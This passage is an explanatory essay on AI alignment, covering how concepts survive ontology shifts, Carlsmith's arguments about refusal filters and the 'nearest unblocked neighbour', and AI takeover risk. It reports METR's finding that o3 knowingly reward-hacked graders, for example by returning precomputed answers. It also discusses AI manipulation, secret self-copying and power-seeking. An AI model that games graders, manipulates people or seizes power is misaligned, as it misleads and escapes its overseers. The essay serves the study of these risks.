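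Graded similarity can preserve a concept through such a shift. The agent knows many facts about diamonds that do not depend on what atoms are made of. For example, diamonds scratch sapphire, bend light strongly, weigh about 3.5 grams per cubic centimetre and burn to carbon dioxide. The agent can check how many of these facts each candidate category in the new physics predicts. The category of nuclei with six protons, joined in the right lattice, predicts them all. Nuclei with fourteen protons (silicon) can form the same lattice, but the result is softer, lighter and opaque. The agent can also examine the diamonds it already has, which are the same stones as before. A concept made of many such connections can survive the loss of its old definition, much as the person who values candy can lose one of her habits and still value it.

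The match is less clear when several new categories fit all the old examples. Nearly all natural carbon has six or seven neutrons per atom. Carbon-14 has eight, which makes it heavier and radioactive, but it forms the same bonds. Arbital asks whether the agent should count it as carbon. The table compares an ordinary diamond with a stone of the same size made entirely of carbon-14, using four measures that agree on every natural diamond.

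| What the agent measures | Ordinary diamond | Carbon-14 stone of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours | 1 | about 1 |
| Mass | 1 | about 1.17 |
| Atoms of the two common kinds of carbon | 1 | 0 |
| Similarity to natural diamonds | 1 | somewhat below 1 |

Before the shift, the agent had no reason to choose between these measures, and it can't determine from its old examples which one to adopt now. Learning more physics wouldn't help, since the agent already knows exactly how the two stones differ. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Even if we know which brain regions and abilities chimpanzees have, we still have to decide how much these matter.

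How much it matters whether carbon-14 diamonds count as diamonds depends on how the agent uses the concept. An agent that aims for typical diamonds can make large numbers of ordinary stones without using carbon-14. If it maximizes mass instead, it has a reason to make carbon-14 diamonds, which are heavier and which it would never have found in nature in any quantity. Graded similarity does not remove the ambiguity, but it gives the agent a reason to make stones that count as diamonds under all the possible meanings.

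### Extending a human concept

Human concepts often need this kind of extension. In the January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith describes much of philosophy as trying to apply familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. Philosophers compare their judgments about particular cases with general principles and revise both until they fit together. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, thinks advanced AIs will have to do the same with concepts such as honesty and harm.

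He suspects that some of these questions have no objectively correct answer. For example, existing moral practices may not settle whether it is permissible to use pigs in medical experiments, and refining the same values in different ways may lead to different verdicts. People can still care which way an AI refines them, because one of those ways is their own. Similarly, he says that after an ontology shift, when our scientific picture changes, whether an old concept still applies may depend partly on whether we are disposed to keep using it.

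Carlsmith doesn't think every mistake at a concept's boundary is a disaster. A self-replicating pattern in a simple computer simulation is an unclear case of life, but whatever makes it unclear also means it has less of what we value in living creatures. The same may be true of carbon-14 diamonds. This is a good answer to the claim that a concept must classify every case correctly, though it works less well if a search is aimed at filling the world with unclear cases.

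Carlsmith's main exception is manipulation. People easily recognize brainwashing but disagree about emotional rhetoric. An AI that can predict how someone will respond to every possible wording will face choices for which human practice offers little guidance. It may not be able to ask, because the situation may be too complicated to explain. Even if it can explain, the same person may approve or object depending on how the question is worded, so the AI has to know what counts as manipulation before it can ask fairly. Carlsmith thinks systematic manipulation of people by AIs could be an existential catastrophe.

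He expects a superintelligence to be able to work out how people would extend their concepts. As with the smile detector, the harder part is getting it to act on that understanding. He suggests training AIs on good examples of people extending a concept, studying how the AIs generalize, and using AIs to help evaluate the results. He also argues that a concept only has to withstand the amount of optimization that an AI at a given level applies to it. One reader objected that human evaluations do not seem safe against superhuman optimization, and added that people disagree so much about philosophy that many human ways of doing it must be wrong.

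Carlsmith would postpone the subtlest questions, such as how to govern space colonization. He would start with AIs that refuse to do things we can recognize as wrong without sophisticated philosophy, such as killing everyone or secretly copying themselves to other computers, and then use those AIs to work on harder cases. But he can't postpone dealing with manipulation, because even AIs that only help with research could manipulate the people they work with.

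### Refusing harmful actions

Carlsmith argued in November 2025 that refusal tolerates more error than maximization. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that current training gives an AI a tangle of strange drives, that the world that would best satisfy these drives has almost no value for people, and that a superintelligence could bring that world about.

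Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts much of this. He thinks AIs trained with current methods may well have strange motivations. He grants that if an AI optimizes extremely hard for a long-term goal that isn't exactly right, the result will be roughly worthless. It follows that current methods are unfit for building an AI that people could safely leave in charge of the future. But he doesn't think anyone should try to build one, and instead wants AIs that follow instructions and reject any chance to seize power.

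For that purpose, he argues, a slightly wrong concept may be good enough. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout its training but differs in some cases outside it. This doesn't mean the AI will lie when it matters. Two people also have slightly different ideas of honesty, yet we can reasonably trust both to be honest in a situation new to them.

He compares recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs with creating the most catlike image possible. Image classifiers recognize cats fairly well despite their adversarial examples, whereas creating the most catlike image puts their concept of a cat under direct optimization. Refusing harmful actions seems to him more like recognizing cats. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action in the world. An AI that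 did look for the most schmonest action might do something odd, but even it would have no obvious reason to take over the world. Most long-term goals do provide one, because power helps achieve them.

How accurate a filter must be depends on how the AI chooses among the plans that pass. Suppose an AI considers 1,000 ways of making money, of which 100 are seriously harmful, and its filter wrongly passes 1% of the harmful ones. On average, one harmful plan gets through along with 900 harmless ones. If harmful plans are no more profitable than the others, the AI picks one about once in 900 tries. But if every harmful plan is more profitable than every harmless one, the AI picks a harmful plan whenever at least one gets through, which happens 63% of the time. In that case, the search for profit favors plans that the filter wrongly passed, even though the AI isn't trying to maximize honesty or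 harmlessness.

Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, which alignment researchers call the *nearest unblocked neighbour*. An AI that won't lie may look for a way to gain power without technically lying. He also concedes that people will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, so they can't avoid the problem by building only short-sighted ones. Giving more weight to the prohibition helps up to a point, but an AI that would do anything to avoid any chance of lying would be useless. He therefore relies partly on limiting what an AI can do. In the example, if only five harmful plans were possible instead of 100, the chance of choosing one would fall from 63% to 5%.

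One commenter expected training to aim the AI's main planning at results and to add such prohibitions only as an outer layer, which a more capable planner would get around. In reply to the book's broader pessimism, Carlsmith argues that current AIs already follow instructions fairly well in situations unlike their training, and that people who count bad behaviour as evidence should count good behaviour too. That is fair, but good behaviour is weaker evidence when an AI has no chance of succeeding at anything worse.

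Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with strange motivations would refuse to seize power, but he still calls relying on this "extremely dangerous". He would use such AIs as briefly as possible, partly to develop ways of building AIs whose motivations people understand better.

### Agents that know they are cheating

Turner's and Carlsmith's arguments both depend on training producing an agent that cares more about its task or instructions than about its grade. A reader of Turner's diamond story explained why training might not do this. If the labellers sometimes mistake a fake for a diamond, an agent that predicts their labels will earn more reward than one that seeks real diamonds. Training would then favour the concept "what the labellers will call a diamond", and the agent would have the same motives as the first boy.

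Language-model agents do something similar. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 tried to cheat in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at a set of AI research tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a fast program but instead found and returned the answer that the grading software had already computed. After such a trick, METR asked o3 ten times whether its behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time.

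On a broader set of software tasks, o3 cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%). METR thought the rate was higher on the research tasks mainly because o3 could see the whole scoring function there. How often an agent exploits a grader therefore seems to depend heavily on how easily it can find a flaw. Both rates come from a 2025 model and may not hold for current ones.

The result counts against the hope that training will reliably strengthen the intended concept when a model already has it. It does not refute Turner's claim that agents avoid fooling themselves, since o3 was fooling someone else's grader. It also doesn't show that o3 wanted high grades for their own sake, because training may have rewarded certain tricks until they became habits. For Carlsmith, the low rate on ordinary tasks is encouraging, but the high rate on the others is not, because an AI that knowingly violates the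 user's wishes lacks the kind of filter he describes.

Christiano was fairly hopeful about adversarial training in 2018, but he has since become much more pessimistic about training in general. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reports that he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he thinks there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. METR's figures support the claim about gaming, at least for one model, but they cannot show whether a model that cheats on a programming task would also try to take control from people. Carlsmith thinks other motives and limited options might still keep such a model from trying.
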